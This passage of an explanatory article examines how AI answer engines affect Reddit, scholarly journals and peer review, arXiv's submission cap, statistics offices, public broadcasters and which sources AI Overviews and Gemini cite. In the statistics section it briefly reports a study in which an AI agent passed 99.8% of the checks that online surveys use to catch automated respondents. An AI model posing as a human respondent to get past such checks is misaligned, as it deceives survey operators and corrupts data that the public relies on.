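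They also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and at some of those dates they found differences between types of community as large as the published effects of AI. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's launch, but those communities had already been shrinking at about that rate. The main comparison covers only ChatGPT's first six months, and people may have changed their habits since.

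Reddit gets most of its revenue from advertising and also sells access to its posts. Its 2024 agreement with Google was reportedly worth $60 million a year, more than most news publishers receive. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that frequent citations in Google's AI Overviews may explain why Reddit gained activity while Wikipedia lost visits.

More comments do not mean more credible content. A person who describes living with an illness knows things a reporter could not easily learn, but usually writes under an invented name, so readers can't hold anyone responsible if the story is false.

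### Journals and the shortage of reviewers

University libraries, research funders and authors' institutions pay for most scholarly publishing, so a journal does not lose advertising revenue when an AI answer summarises one of its papers. Visits still matter a little, because librarians check a journal's download counts before renewing a subscription. A chatbot that answers from the abstract could reduce those downloads, making a useful journal look little used.

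Text that is easy to produce is a more serious problem for journals. AI reduces the time needed to write a paper, but somebody still has to decide whether the paper is right, and most reviewers do this without pay. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, asks for three reviews of each and publishes 250. It needs 12 reviews per published paper. If it also receives 1,000 weak papers and still publishes 250, it needs 24. Editors can reject some papers without review, but then they have to do more of the checking themselves.

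On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

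Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Most researchers probably never post more than two papers a month, so the limit affects only the most prolific. It also applies regardless of quality, so it may delay a good third paper while letting through two bad ones from somebody else.

AI can both write papers and check them, and it already finds errors in proofs and code that human reviewers missed. It is less useful for checking whether an experiment took place as described, which human reviewers usually can't do either without seeing the original data.

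### Statistics offices and public broadcasters

A statistics office depends on people to answer its questions. In October 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended the main estimates from its Labour Force Survey after the response rate fell to about 17%. AI could make surveys harder to trust, though it did not cause that fall. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI agent passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents. Official surveys that choose households by address are safer from such agents than online panels that anyone can join.

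Statistics offices also need protection from political interference, which web traffic can't provide. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures.

Public broadcasters depend even more on political support. In July 2025 the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting over two years, again for reasons unrelated to AI. Visits matter indirectly, because voters are more likely to defend a service they know they use. If people get the BBC's reporting from a chatbot without noticing the source, it is plausible that fewer will object when politicians propose cutting the licence fee that pays for it, but nobody has measured this.

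### Which sources AI answers cite

Institutional funding keeps a source in business but does not guarantee that AI users will see the source's work. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages that Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini cited for the same queries. On average, Overviews and ordinary search shared only 18% of their sources. Both AI services cited government and educational sites less often than ordinary search did, and Overviews cited Google's own sites, such as YouTube, more often.

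Overviews and Gemini also cited popular sites less often than ordinary search did. One of the web's 1,000 most popular sites came first in 53% of ordinary search results, 40% of Overviews and 33% of Gemini's answers. This helps smaller sites, which may be excellent, but being well known does less to get a site cited.

For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues judged the sources using an outside rating service that covered only about half of them. It rated 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search as having low or medium credibility, compared with a slightly higher 11.4% in Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Overviews cited congress.gov less often than ordinary search did, but cited the *New York Times* and AP News more often.

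Some reputable sources were missing from Gemini's answers because they had chosen to be. It never cited 21 well-known publishers, among them the BBC, NPR, *Nature*, Wiley and Consumer Reports, all of which block the crawler setting that Google uses for Gemini. A scholarly publisher that earns its money from libraries can afford to refuse. People who ask Gemini about a disease then get an answer that does not cite *Nature*, and the publisher's accounts give it little reason to reconsider. (The study used an older and relatively small Gemini model, so newer ones may choose differently among the sites that remain.)

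### Where more money would help

The newspaper precedent best fits health, reference and review sites funded by advertising. Advertising revenue from visits pays for doctors and product tests, so payments from AI companies could keep some of that work going. The precedent fits Wikipedia, which relies on donations, less well, and it hardly fits statistics offices at all.

Money is less useful where volunteers do the work. If the Wikimedia Foundation divided its entire $207 million a year among Wikipedia's 273,000 editors, each would get only about $760, and nothing would be left for servers. Payment may not attract many more reviewers to journals either. When *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 per review to some of the people it invited, 53% of them agreed to review, compared with 48% of those offered nothing.
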